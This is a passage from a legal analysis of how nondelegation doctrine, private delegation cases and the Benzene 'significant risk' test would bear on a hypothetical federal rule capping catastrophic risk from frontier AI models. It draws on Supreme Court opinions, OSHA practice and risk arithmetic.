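Justice William Rehnquist had taken a much stricter view in the Benzene case, formally *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The law required the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". If a chemical has no known safe level, any exposure leaves some risk, and reducing exposure costs money. Rehnquist thought Congress had to choose whether to weigh expected deaths against the industry's costs or put life above everything except massive damage to the industry, and that it had avoided the choice.

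He supported this with the history of the bill. An early version required standards under which no employee would suffer any impairment of health, which Rehnquist read as demanding a safe level or zero. Senator Jacob Javits worried that this meant absolute safety regardless of feasibility, so a committee added the word "feasibly". Senator Peter Dominick objected that the revised text could still close every business in the country. The final compromise changed the wording to "to the extent feasible". Rehnquist called the requirement "a legislative mirage" that members of Congress could interpret however they liked.

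Rehnquist then found nothing else to justify the delegation. No settled earlier practice gave "feasible" a meaning. The Secretary, unlike the President in foreign affairs, had no independent constitutional power over the subject. Nor did Congress need to be vague, because the choice was clear, if difficult. He would have struck down the provision for any substance without a known or achievable safe level. Until Congress acted, the Secretary would have had to set a completely safe standard or none.

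Rehnquist's argument applies easily to AI. A limit on catastrophic risk trades a small chance of mass death against whatever people would gain from the model, and if Congress asked only for "acceptable" risk, it would not have said how to make that trade. But no other Justice joined his opinion in 1980, and in 2001 he joined Scalia's in *Whitman*. The two positions can be reconciled because Scalia also held that the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets air quality standards, so in that statute Congress had made the choice between lives and money.

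### A revival that lost votes

Justice Neil Gorsuch tried to restore a stricter doctrine in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The case concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration would apply to people convicted before Congress passed it. Justice Elena Kagan's lead opinion upheld the law by reading it to require that these people be registered as soon as feasible. Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that Congress must set the policy that governs private conduct. In his view, the executive may fill in details, find the facts that trigger a rule, or exercise powers that are not purely legislative.

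Justice Samuel Alito was willing to reconsider the doctrine in another case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in *Gundy*, wrote later in 2019 that Gorsuch's opinion deserved further consideration and traced its ideas to Rehnquist's opinion in the Benzene case. This brought the number of justices potentially willing to reconsider the doctrine to five.

Allstates Refractory Contractors, an Ohio company, challenged OSHA's power to issue safety standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. A divided panel of the Sixth Circuit upheld the power in 2023, finding enough guidance in the purposes of the Occupational Safety and Health Act and in its limitation to workplaces. Judge John Nalbandian dissented because he thought the phrase left the agency to decide for itself when and how strictly to regulate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in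 July 2024. Justice Thomas objected that if this grant did not hand over legislative power, it was hard to imagine one that would. Justice Gorsuch was the only other justice to note that he would have heard the case.

### Why the Court did not require a number

*Consumers' Research*, decided on June 27, 2025, concerned the money that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecommunications companies to fund its subsidies. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount but had set no rate or maximum. The challengers called the charge a tax and argued that Congress had to set a numerical cap.

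Kagan, writing for six Justices, replied that the Court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, and that many financial regulators raise money under similar laws. She also thought a numerical limit could be worthless. Under the challengers' theory, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but could not impose a tight limit in words. An AI statute could have the same defect if it let Commerce tolerate any annual risk of catastrophe up to 50%, since that limit would constrain almost nothing.

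Kagan also had to ask what the money was for, because the word "sufficient" was not enough by itself. The rest of the statute answered that question. It names the beneficiaries, including rural areas, poor households and schools, and covers only services that are essential, affordable and already widely used. Congress could describe the supported services as "evolving" because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. That reasoning would help an AI law, which would also have to keep up with changing technology.

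Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought that a power as important as taxation usually requires Congress to set the rate, or perhaps a cap, but they did not ask the Court to replace the intelligible principle test. Gorsuch thought even a foolishly high cap would have some value, because members of Congress would have to defend it to voters. He also argued that a familiar phrase like "just and reasonable", which has a long history in the regulation of monopoly prices, might mean little in other settings.

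The two sides disagreed about whether the statute had restrained the FCC. Gorsuch calculated that spending had nearly doubled since 1998, after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programs were running, and found that the amount charged had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline seems fairer, but spending could also have stayed stable because the agency chose to limit it, rather than because the law required it to.

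Kavanaugh joined the majority but would treat delegations to independent agencies, whose leaders the President cannot freely fire, as a more serious constitutional problem. He suggested, as one solution, requiring such agencies to get Congress's approval for their rules. Commerce is an ordinary executive department, so his concern would arise only if Congress gave the decision to an independent AI commission. Kavanaugh also thought the nondelegation doctrine should play an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy.

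He attributed the lost momentum partly to the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine, which had already eased many of the worries about broad delegations. Yale Journal on Regulation's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future* finds this persuasive and expects that, if the Court does anything more, it will probably require Congress to give more guidance when it delegates larger powers. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, suggests that justices who tolerate broad delegations can still restrain an agency by reading its statute narrowly, as Kagan arguably did here and in *Gundy*.

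### Thomas's line between domestic and foreign power

Thomas set out a different theory in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision. He believes Congress may never delegate its "core legislative power", even in a clearly worded statute. He defines this as the power to make rules under which the government can take away life, liberty or property. He thinks Congress can freely delegate many other powers, such as raising armies and regulating foreign commerce. He includes tariffs among these because people in the founding era regarded importing as a privilege rather than a right.

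Much of his evidence comes from early statutes. In 1794, for example, Congress let the President stop ships from leaving American ports whenever "the public safety shall so require". Gorsuch disputes this account of the history, although he agrees that Congress has more freedom to delegate in foreign affairs.

Under Thomas's theory, Commerce could probably use a very open standard to refuse a license to export a model's weights. But the example rule would stop an American company from selling to Americans, presumably by threatening a fine, so Thomas would almost certainly say that Congress had to make that rule itself.

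### A statute that asks for "acceptable" risk

Suppose Congress passed a law with one operative sentence, "The Secretary of Commerce shall keep the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI models at an acceptable level," and Commerce then adopted the example rule.

The government could cite the many vague phrases that courts have upheld, including "public interest". The Atomic Energy Act's "adequate protection" standard is not much more precise, and the government has licensed reactors under it for decades. The sentence also identifies a general policy of preventing catastrophes.

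But "acceptable" gives less guidance than "requisite" or "sufficient". Funding is sufficient for some purpose, and an air standard is requisite to protect health, so a judge can at least ask whether the agency went too far or not far enough. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what someone is willing to give up for safety. The sentence does not specify whether a model's benefits count, or how many deaths make a catastrophe. If one Secretary chose 1 in 1,000 and the next chose 1 in a billion, a judge would have trouble finding that either had broken the law. The power would also cover a whole industry, so the courts would expect more guidance than usual.

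The present Court would still probably uphold the law, particularly if its other provisions defined the harm and the factors to consider. Judges try to read statutes as constitutional, and they could use those provisions to narrow what "acceptable" means. If the law contained only that sentence, the outcome would be much less certain, because the sentence would be close to the provisions the Court struck down in 1935.

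The dissenters would probably reject even the fuller version. Under Gorsuch's approach in *Gundy*, the level of risk is the policy itself, not a detail that an agency may fill in. Thomas would object that the law lets an official write rules for private conduct, however many factors Congress listed. Alito is harder to predict because he has not set out a full theory of his own.

Congress could try to satisfy Gorsuch by writing the limit of 1 in 100,000 into the statute and leaving Commerce to determine whether each model exceeded it, which looks like the fact-finding he allows. Congress would then be accountable for the goal, but Commerce would still have most of the practical power. Estimates of a model's risk could differ so widely that an official who chose between them could decide the outcome almost as freely as one who chose the limit.

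The doctrine also makes it harder to base the example rule on the Defense Production Act. The more broadly Commerce read "allocate" and "necessary or appropriate", the less guidance those words would provide, and a judge could cite that as a reason to read them narrowly.

### Approving a developer's own limit

An agency that approved each company's risk tolerance would also face the objection that the government had handed its power to a private business. The private nondelegation doctrine limits such transfers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because private companies often have interests opposed to those of the people they would govern.

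Congress responded with a new law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the agency remained in charge. The Court followed the same reasoning in *Consumers' Research*. A private company owned by an association of carriers estimates the FCC's subsidy costs each quarter, but its figures have no legal effect until the FCC adopts them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result and doubted that a separate private nondelegation doctrine exists.

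A law that merely required each AI developer to publish a limit for its own models and obey it would probably raise no serious delegation problem, because the developer would not be governing its competitors, as the companies in *Carter Coal* were. A problem would arise if an industry group could set a limit for every developer, including nonmembers. One might also arise if a company's own limit automatically protected it from lawsuits, because the company would then be helping to decide the rights of people its model might harm.

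Requiring Commerce's approval would solve much of this, provided that Commerce could refuse. But Congress would also have to guide Commerce's decision. The codes in *Schechter* needed the President's approval, but the Court still held the delegation unconstitutional because the statute set no real standard for granting it. A law requiring Commerce to approve "acceptable" frameworks would therefore have the same weakness as one requiring it to choose an acceptable risk directly.

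### How much control the agency must keep

The main current dispute about private regulators involves horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in 2022 because, as Judge Duncan later explained, the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress then gave the FTC the power to cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, and the courts accepted the rulemaking part of the scheme.

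The Fifth and Sixth Circuits still disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law because the FTC can reverse the Authority's decisions and make rules that protect people from overly broad subpoenas, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. The Supreme Court sent the cases back after *Consumers' Research*, but neither court changed its position. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, reading the new decision as based on the FCC's final authority. The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded in June that the decision did not affect its earlier ruling. It objected that the Authority can investigate, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so", as quoted in TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*. In September, the Congressional Research Service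 (2026) still described the courts as divided.

For AI, the split matters most if Congress wants private auditors to police developers. Under either view, an auditor could constitutionally test models and report to Commerce. But the Fifth Circuit would probably find it unconstitutional to let the auditor fine a developer or block a release before Commerce had considered the matter, even if Commerce could reverse the decision later.

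The constitutional standard for an agency's review of a private company's work is low. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* complained that the FCC almost always accepted the private company's figures. Kagan answered that the number of rejections does not matter as long as nothing takes effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A high approval rate can also have an innocent explanation. Former commissioners say the company shares its projections with the FCC informally before submitting them, so the two may settle disagreements at that stage.

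That answer is less reassuring when a developer proposes its own risk tolerance. The FCC's rules fix who receives subsidies and how to calculate them, and the company "may not make policy". It mostly estimates what the programs will cost and corrects any mistake in a later quarter. The developer would be making the central policy choice, and nobody can wait to see whether a 1 in 10,000 risk estimate was right before correcting it.

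Suppose a developer proposed to release models with up to a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million Americans, ten times the limit in the example rule. To review this independently, Commerce would compare that tolerance with a standard drawn from the statute, examine the test results itself and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. It could demand a stricter limit. Commerce would be rubber-stamping the proposal if it only checked that the framework had all the required sections and accepted the company's number because the company had chosen it.

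Under *Consumers' Research*, Commerce's approval of a developer's framework without real review might survive a private nondelegation challenge if Commerce had the legal power to reject the framework. The approval would be far more vulnerable under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a reasoned decision. Even the constitutional defense could weaken if the framework became binding because Commerce had failed to read it by a deadline, since no official would have made the decision. The FCC's figures are also "deemed approved" after 14 days, but Justice Kagan accepted this because the agency had already reviewed and published them.

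## Proving the risk is significant: the Benzene case

An agency with a clear and constitutional power to regulate a danger may still have to prove that the danger is large enough to be worth regulating. OSHA lost the Benzene case in 1980 because it had not proved this. Rehnquist objected on constitutional grounds, but the other four justices who ruled against OSHA relied on the wording of its statute. Their reasoning would matter a great deal to Commerce, which would be trying to regulate a catastrophe that has never happened.

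### OSHA's case against benzene

Benzene is a common industrial chemical found in gasoline and many solvents. Breathing enough of it kills within minutes, and lower concentrations can damage the blood over years. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, averaged over a shift. Researchers had already begun to link benzene to leukemia, but in 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, saw no reason to lower the limit, because every known case involved much heavier exposure.

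By 1976 NIOSH considered the link between benzene and leukemia proven, and the next year it reported that workers at two Ohio plants had developed leukemia at five or more times the expected rate. The report mistakenly said that exposures there had generally stayed below 15 ppm. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm. A court blocked it before it took effect, so OSHA proposed the same limit as an ordinary rule and adopted it in February 1978.

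OSHA did not think it had to show that 10 ppm was dangerous. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit at the lowest level the affected industries could meet and remain viable. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether workers were at risk at 10 ppm.

OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 ppm. Once it conceded that exposures at the Ohio plants had been higher than NIOSH first thought, its only remaining study was one by Dow Chemical. Dow found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals too, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure. An industry witness calculated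 that benzene exposure under the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate and said it could not produce its own, though it thought the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable".

The rule was expensive for the number of people it protected. OSHA expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million on first-year operating costs so that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The rule did not cover the 795,000 people who worked at gas stations.

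### A threshold hidden in a definition

The vote was five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined in full and Justice Lewis Powell joined in large part. Rehnquist voted with them but on other grounds, so no opinion had a majority.

OSHA relied on section 6(b)(5) of its statute, which tells the Secretary of Labor to set the standard for toxic materials that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material harm to health. Read alone, that appears to require the lowest feasible exposure limit. Stevens started instead from section 3(8), which defines a standard as "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". If a standard is necessary to make a workplace safe, he reasoned, the workplace must be unsafe without it. A safe workplace need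 not be free of all risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. So before OSHA can issue a permanent standard, it must find that workers face a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it.

Stevens also worried about how much power OSHA's reading would give it. NIOSH had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively classified 269 of them as proven. If any trace of a carcinogen justified the strictest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs on most of American industry for very little benefit. Without a clear mandate, he would not assume that Congress had granted such an "unprecedented power". This passage is why the case looks like a forerunner of the major questions doctrine. He added that if the law did not require OSHA to find a significant risk, it might delegate so much legislative power that it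 would be unconstitutional, and he preferred a reading that avoided the problem.

OSHA's own conduct supported his argument, because the agency did not act as if it had to eliminate every feasible risk. Some unions had argued that parts of the industry could reduce exposure to well below 1 ppm, but OSHA set one limit for everyone, largely for convenience. It also excused employers from giving medical examinations to workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm.

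### What the agency has to show

Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. The agency only has to show that the risk is probably significant, and a significant risk can be quite small, so this standard does not require a better than even chance of harm.

He gave two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is plainly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapors with 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well think it is. The examples leave a millionfold gap between them, and they use different units, since the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who took five such drinks a day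 for 45 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 12,000, which is much harder to dismiss.

Stevens probably did not intend readers to rely heavily on the examples. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability. The agency had to support its estimate of a risk with substantial evidence, but he accepted that deciding whether a risk of that size is significant is largely a matter of policy. Because the statute required the "best available evidence" and not certainty, he also allowed OSHA to interpret the data on carcinogens cautiously, at the risk of protecting workers too much, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions.

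He thought OSHA had managed this for other substances. It had calculated, for example, that coke oven emissions caused over 200 extra deaths a year among 21,000 workers. For vinyl chloride, it had an experiment in which 100 of 200 animals died over 11 months of exposure. If OSHA was unsure where to set a limit, it could require monitoring and medical tests below that limit, then use the results to check its assumptions.

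### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, called the threshold finding a fabrication. He pointed out that Congress routinely puts phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory laws, and that the Court had never before used one to override a more specific instruction. He added that when senators worried that section 6(b)(5) would demand absolute safety, nobody said that section 3(8) already prevented this.

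Marshall's practical objection is more relevant to AI. Benzene-induced leukemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and few employers had recorded past exposures. Limits near 10 ppm were also recent, so direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for a long time. Requiring numbers would then leave the Secretary either unable to act or forced to "deceive the public" with calculations based on arbitrary assumptions, while workers bore the risk of scientific ignorance.

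Stevens answered that OSHA had rejected an existing estimate, partly because it believed only absolute safety would do, so a lack of data was not what defeated it. This is a fair description of what OSHA wrote. But Marshall was probably right about the statute, because a general definition is an odd place for Congress to put the main limit on an agency's power.

Powell took a position between them that may matter more for AI than either. He agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk, but he did not think it always had to quantify the risk. If OSHA had substantial evidence that no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, it could rely on the weight of expert opinion. He voted against the rule because he thought OSHA had narrowly failed to prove its case and had not explained why the benefits justified the cost. As Marshall noted, Powell and the four dissenters made a majority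 for the view that an agency may act against a risk it cannot measure.

Marshall predicted that the Court would eventually abandon the plurality's approach, but it has not. According to Open Casebook's *What does "safe" mean?*, OSHA took the plurality's language seriously and tried to conform to it in all its later regulations.

### How one in a thousand became the reference point

OSHA adopted the higher of Stevens's two examples, a risk of one death per 1,000 workers. The Court had practically said that an agency could regulate a risk of that size, so a rule aimed at a risk at least that large would be relatively safe from legal challenge. Stevens had not said how long the exposure should last, so OSHA took the duration from section 6(b)(5), which protects an employee exposed for "the period of his working life". In its rule on hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer,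 OSHA (2006) explained that it had always assumed a working life of 45 years, from age 20 to 65.

Benzene easily passed this test once OSHA applied it, by which time the evidence had improved. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) reconstructed workers' total exposures from old air samples, filling the gaps by interpolation. Leukemia deaths were close to the normal rate among the least exposed workers and about 66 times that rate among the most exposed. A worker who spent 45 years at 10 ppm would have been in the most exposed group. OSHA estimated that a working life at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that a limit of 1 ppm would reduce this to about 10. The final rule, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), set the same limit the Court had struck down seven years earlier.

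*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* calculated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987, while the regulation was delayed, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukemia. The Court is not solely to blame for the delay, since OSHA took most of those years to write a new rule. But the episode partly supports Marshall, because the danger turned out to be much worse than the industry witness had estimated.

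The remaining risk at 1 ppm of benzene is about ten times OSHA's reference point of 1 in 1,000. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) puts the concentration for a 1 in 1,000 risk at 0.15 ppm. Similarly, OSHA estimated that its new chromium limit would leave 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, down from 100 to 350, and described even the lower risk as clearly significant. OSHA thus uses 1 in 1,000 to decide whether it may regulate, then sets the limit based mostly on what industry can achieve.

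The U.S. Supreme Court had approved that second step in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the Cotton Dust case. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to weigh the costs of a standard against its benefits, a question the Benzene case had left open. By five votes to three, the justices held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and favored workers' health. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) suggested that the opinion might even forbid OSHA to base such standards on cost-benefit analysis. So OSHA must prove that a risk is significant, but it need not then show that reducing the risk is worth the money.

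Proving the risk separately for every substance is slow. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by setting limits for 428 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 (*AFL-CIO v. OSHA*). The court accepted that OSHA could combine many substances in one proceeding, but required it to show for each one that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. For many of the substances, OSHA had offered little more than a summary of studies and an unexplained safety factor. Employers went back to the older limits, many of which date from 1971.

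The 1992 decision is a warning for anyone who wants to regulate AI models as a class. Commerce could probably write one rule for all frontier models, because they share much of their technology and raise many of the same dangers. The rule would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if Commerce had good evidence about biological weapons but also used the rule to limit cyberattacks and loss of control with little analysis.

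The significant risk test still applies to OSHA, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is now used outside the agency too. In November 2026 a California safety board proposed cutting the state's exposure limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, from 25 ppm to 0.24 ppm. The board estimated that a full career at the current limit would cause 106 cancer cases per 1,000 workers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). It chose the proposed limit to reduce that to 1 case per 1,000.

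### A million deaths on OSHA's scale

Suppose that frontier models, taken together, had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that killed a million Americans. That chance is a hundred times the limit the example rule sets for a single model. The risk would amount to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which most people would surely call significant.

OSHA's usual method gives a different answer. In a population of about 340 million, a catastrophe of this size would kill 1 person in 340. If its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, each person's annual risk of dying in it is 1 in 340,000. Over 45 years this adds up to about 0.13 in 1,000, well below OSHA's reference point. The method in *Occupational Fatal Injury Lifetime Risk within Industries* (1998), which removes each year's deaths from the population before counting the next year's, gives practically the same result because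 the annual risk is so small.

For each person's risk to reach 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to be about 1 in 130:

| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Average deaths a year | Each person's risk over 45 years | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0013 in 1,000 | 0.045% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 in 1,000 | 4.4% |
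| 1 in 130 | 7,700 | 1 in 1,000 | 29% |

The last row is hard to accept as a starting point for regulation, because an agency that mechanically copied OSHA's practice would not act until the country had nearly a 30% chance of losing a million people within a working lifetime.

The threshold finding concerns the danger that exists without the rule, so Commerce would need to show that developers would otherwise release models with a significantly higher risk, not that a 1 in 100,000 chance is itself significant. The example rule would ban a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, although the resulting risk to each person over 45 years would be about 75 times smaller than OSHA's reference point. The model's developer could argue that Commerce was forbidding a risk without having shown that it was significant, as OSHA had tried to do in 1978.

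Commerce could answer that the risk should be measured across all models together. If 20 models each had a 1 in 2,600 chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk would reach the 1 in 130 level, even though each model alone would fall far short of it. This is a good answer if Commerce can show how many such models there are likely to be. OSHA similarly considers risk over a worker's whole career, which may include several employers.

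A developer could also challenge the 45-year period by pointing out that companies replace their models every year or so and that nobody knows what AI will be like in 2071. A person exposed to the risk for only two years would have a much smaller chance of dying than the table shows. OSHA can assume exposure over a full working life because Congress told it to, but none of the statutes available to Commerce contains a similar instruction. Commerce would have to argue that the danger comes from the continuing practice of releasing new models and will persist after any particular model is replaced.

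### Which deaths to count

OSHA's measure, the risk to each worker, suits the problem it was designed for. A few hundred workers in one kind of plant may face a severe risk that barely shows up in national statistics, and this measure reveals it. It also stops an agency from calling a trivial risk significant just because many people share it. A hazard with a one in a million chance of killing each American in a year would cause an average of 340 deaths, and many ordinary products and activities are probably at least that dangerous.

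Measuring risk per person leaves out most of what people fear about catastrophes. The benzene industry's own estimate of two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is a risk of about 0.5 in 1,000 for each worker over 45 years. The AI risk in the middle row of the table is only about a quarter as large for each person, but its expected deaths per year are 3,000 times as high.

The deaths would also come all at once, unlike those from benzene. When OSHA sets a benzene limit too high, some workers fall ill, researchers notice, and the agency can tighten the limit. Stevens relied on this when he suggested medical testing as a check on OSHA's assumptions. An agency that misjudged a catastrophic risk would get no gradual warning. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be about a 96% chance of getting through 45 years without a catastrophe, so a long clean record would be very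 weak evidence that the limit was right. A million sudden deaths would also overwhelm hospitals and perhaps governments, which would harm people who survived the event itself.

For these reasons, the chance of the event and the number of people it would kill are probably the better measure for an AI rule. The plurality opinion allows this, since Stevens never said that significance had to mean one person's lifetime risk, and the coke-oven example he approved used total deaths. An agency that kept the individual measure could still choose a lower reference point than 1 in 1,000, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it set limits on benzene emissions into outdoor air.

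The choice of risk measure still has to fit the statute. Congress told OSHA to make sure that "no employee" suffers harm, so it was natural to measure the risk to an individual employee. Under a law about catastrophes, the natural measure would be the chance of a catastrophe. The Defense Production Act concerns the national defense, so it suggests neither measure. Commerce could reasonably argue that a million sudden deaths would weaken the country's defenses in a way that a million deaths spread over decades would not.

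### Evidence without past events

Even with the better measure, Commerce would have to show that the chance is probably high enough to matter. Open Casebook divides the assessment of a health risk into four steps. Researchers identify a hazard, work out how harm varies with dose, find out how much exposure people get, and combine these into an estimate of how many people will be harmed.

For AI, the evidence is strongest at the first step. Testers can check whether a model finds unknown software flaws or gives accurate advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. These tests serve roughly the same purpose as animal experiments on chemicals, which have helped OSHA set some very strict limits. *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996), for instance, relied on animal and human data to cut the exposure limit from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm.

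The comparison weakens at the later steps. A toxicologist who gives mice a chemical can count how many die, then use well-known, though disputed, methods to extrapolate from mice to people and from high doses to low ones. A tester who gets a model to explain a step in making a virus has observed no deaths and has no established method for estimating the yearly probability of a million deaths from that explanation. That probability depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they could have found the information elsewhere, and how well they would do the laboratory work.

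Commerce could try to estimate each of these separately and multiply them together, but the errors would multiply too. If four such estimates had a product of 1 in 1,000 a year, and each could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 12 to 1 in 81,000 if all the errors pointed the same way. Evidence that uncertain cannot show whether a model is just above or just below the example rule's limit. It might still support a finding that the overall risk is probably significant, because that only requires most of the plausible range to lie above some threshold. That finding could depend on how risk is measured. A central estimate of 1 in 1,000 would pass if Commerce treated an average of 1,000 deaths a year as significant, but fail if a court insisted on OSHA's 1 in 1,000 risk for each person.

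Powell's opinion suggests that Commerce would first have to document that existing methods cannot produce a reasonable number, then collect test results and expert testimony and explain why they show a serious danger. Marshall quoted *FPC v. Florida Power & Light Co.* (1972) for the principle that well-reasoned expert testimony can itself be substantial evidence when nobody has first-hand evidence and no empirical evidence contradicts it. Experts disagree sharply about AI, but courts reviewing technical judgments do not usually require unanimity.

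Powell's approach fits the example rule poorly. If Commerce told a court that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, it could hardly require every developer to prove that its own probability was below 1 in 100,000. The approach is much better suited to a rule that requires particular safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold.

Commerce would also need to avoid OSHA's original mistake. Suppose it kept any model that might help kill a million people off the market until the developer proved the model safe. Legally, that rule would closely resemble the presumption about carcinogens that got the 1978 rule struck down, because it would ask the developer to rule out a danger that the agency had not shown to exist. The rule may be sensible policy, and OpenAI was free to apply a similar presumption to itself when it tightened security around its Astra model, but an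 agency under a statute like OSHA's cannot impose one on others.

An agency could more easily begin with monitoring, which the plurality described as a backstop. OSHA did this for mills that process cottonseed, where the evidence of lung disease came mostly from foreign workers with very high exposures. As a Department of Justice brief recounts, medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was, and OSHA required it. Commerce could similarly require developers to test their models and report dangerous incidents before it had enough evidence to limit releases. It would still need a statute that let it collect the information, but it has a better chance of finding one because section 705 of the Defense Production Act already covers much of this.

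Commerce would also have to show that its rule would reduce the danger. OSHA could assume that less benzene in the air would mean fewer cancers. But a ban on releasing a model does nothing about accidents inside the company that built it, and might accomplish little if a foreign developer offered an equivalent model a few months later. A developer that could not deny the risk might have more success arguing that the rule would not reduce it.

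### Other agencies and other laws

The Benzene case does not automatically apply to Commerce. Stevens was interpreting one definition in one statute, and Congress can write others differently. The federal pesticide law, which he cited as a contrast, makes manufacturers show that their products are still safe when the government moves to suspend them. By contrast, Congress required OSHA to find a "grave danger" before issuing emergency workplace standards.

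Mine safety is a closer test, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration sets exposure limits under a clause nearly identical to section 6(b)(5). But its statute has no equivalent of the definition in section 3(8), so the agency has a good argument that it can act without first finding a significant risk. It has kept its limits largely intact under an administration generally skeptical of regulation. In November 2026 it proposed changing the medical and monitoring requirements in its 2024 silica dust rule, but not the exposure limit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026).

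If Commerce relied on Title I of the Defense Production Act, a developer could point out that its phrase "necessary or appropriate" closely resembles the one Stevens used. The resemblance is not conclusive, because Stevens got most of his threshold from the word "safe", which the Title I clause does not contain. But his doubt that Congress would let an agency spend hundreds of millions of dollars of other people's money on a risk that might be negligible would easily apply here too, and the major questions doctrine would probably make a judge today even more doubtful.

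A new statute could remove most of the doubt. If Congress found that frontier models pose a serious risk of catastrophe, or required developers to prove their models safe before release, Commerce would not have to make the threshold finding of significant risk itself. If Congress only told Commerce to make rules "reasonably necessary" for safety, a court would very likely require a finding like the one OSHA failed to make.

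## Choosing the number: levels other agencies accept

Even if Commerce proved that frontier models pose a significant risk, it would have to explain why it chose a limit of 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Several agencies have had to defend similar numbers. Congress mostly gave them general language about safety, so officials chose the levels themselves, in units that are hard to compare.

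### The Vinyl Chloride decision

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that, in its Administrator's judgment, "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes cancer, and nobody could identify a harmless concentration of it. The EPA worried that the law might require zero emissions, which could have closed the whole industry. In 1976 it instead required plants to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. It estimated that uncontrolled plants might cause up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. It never said whether the risk that remained after controls was safe.

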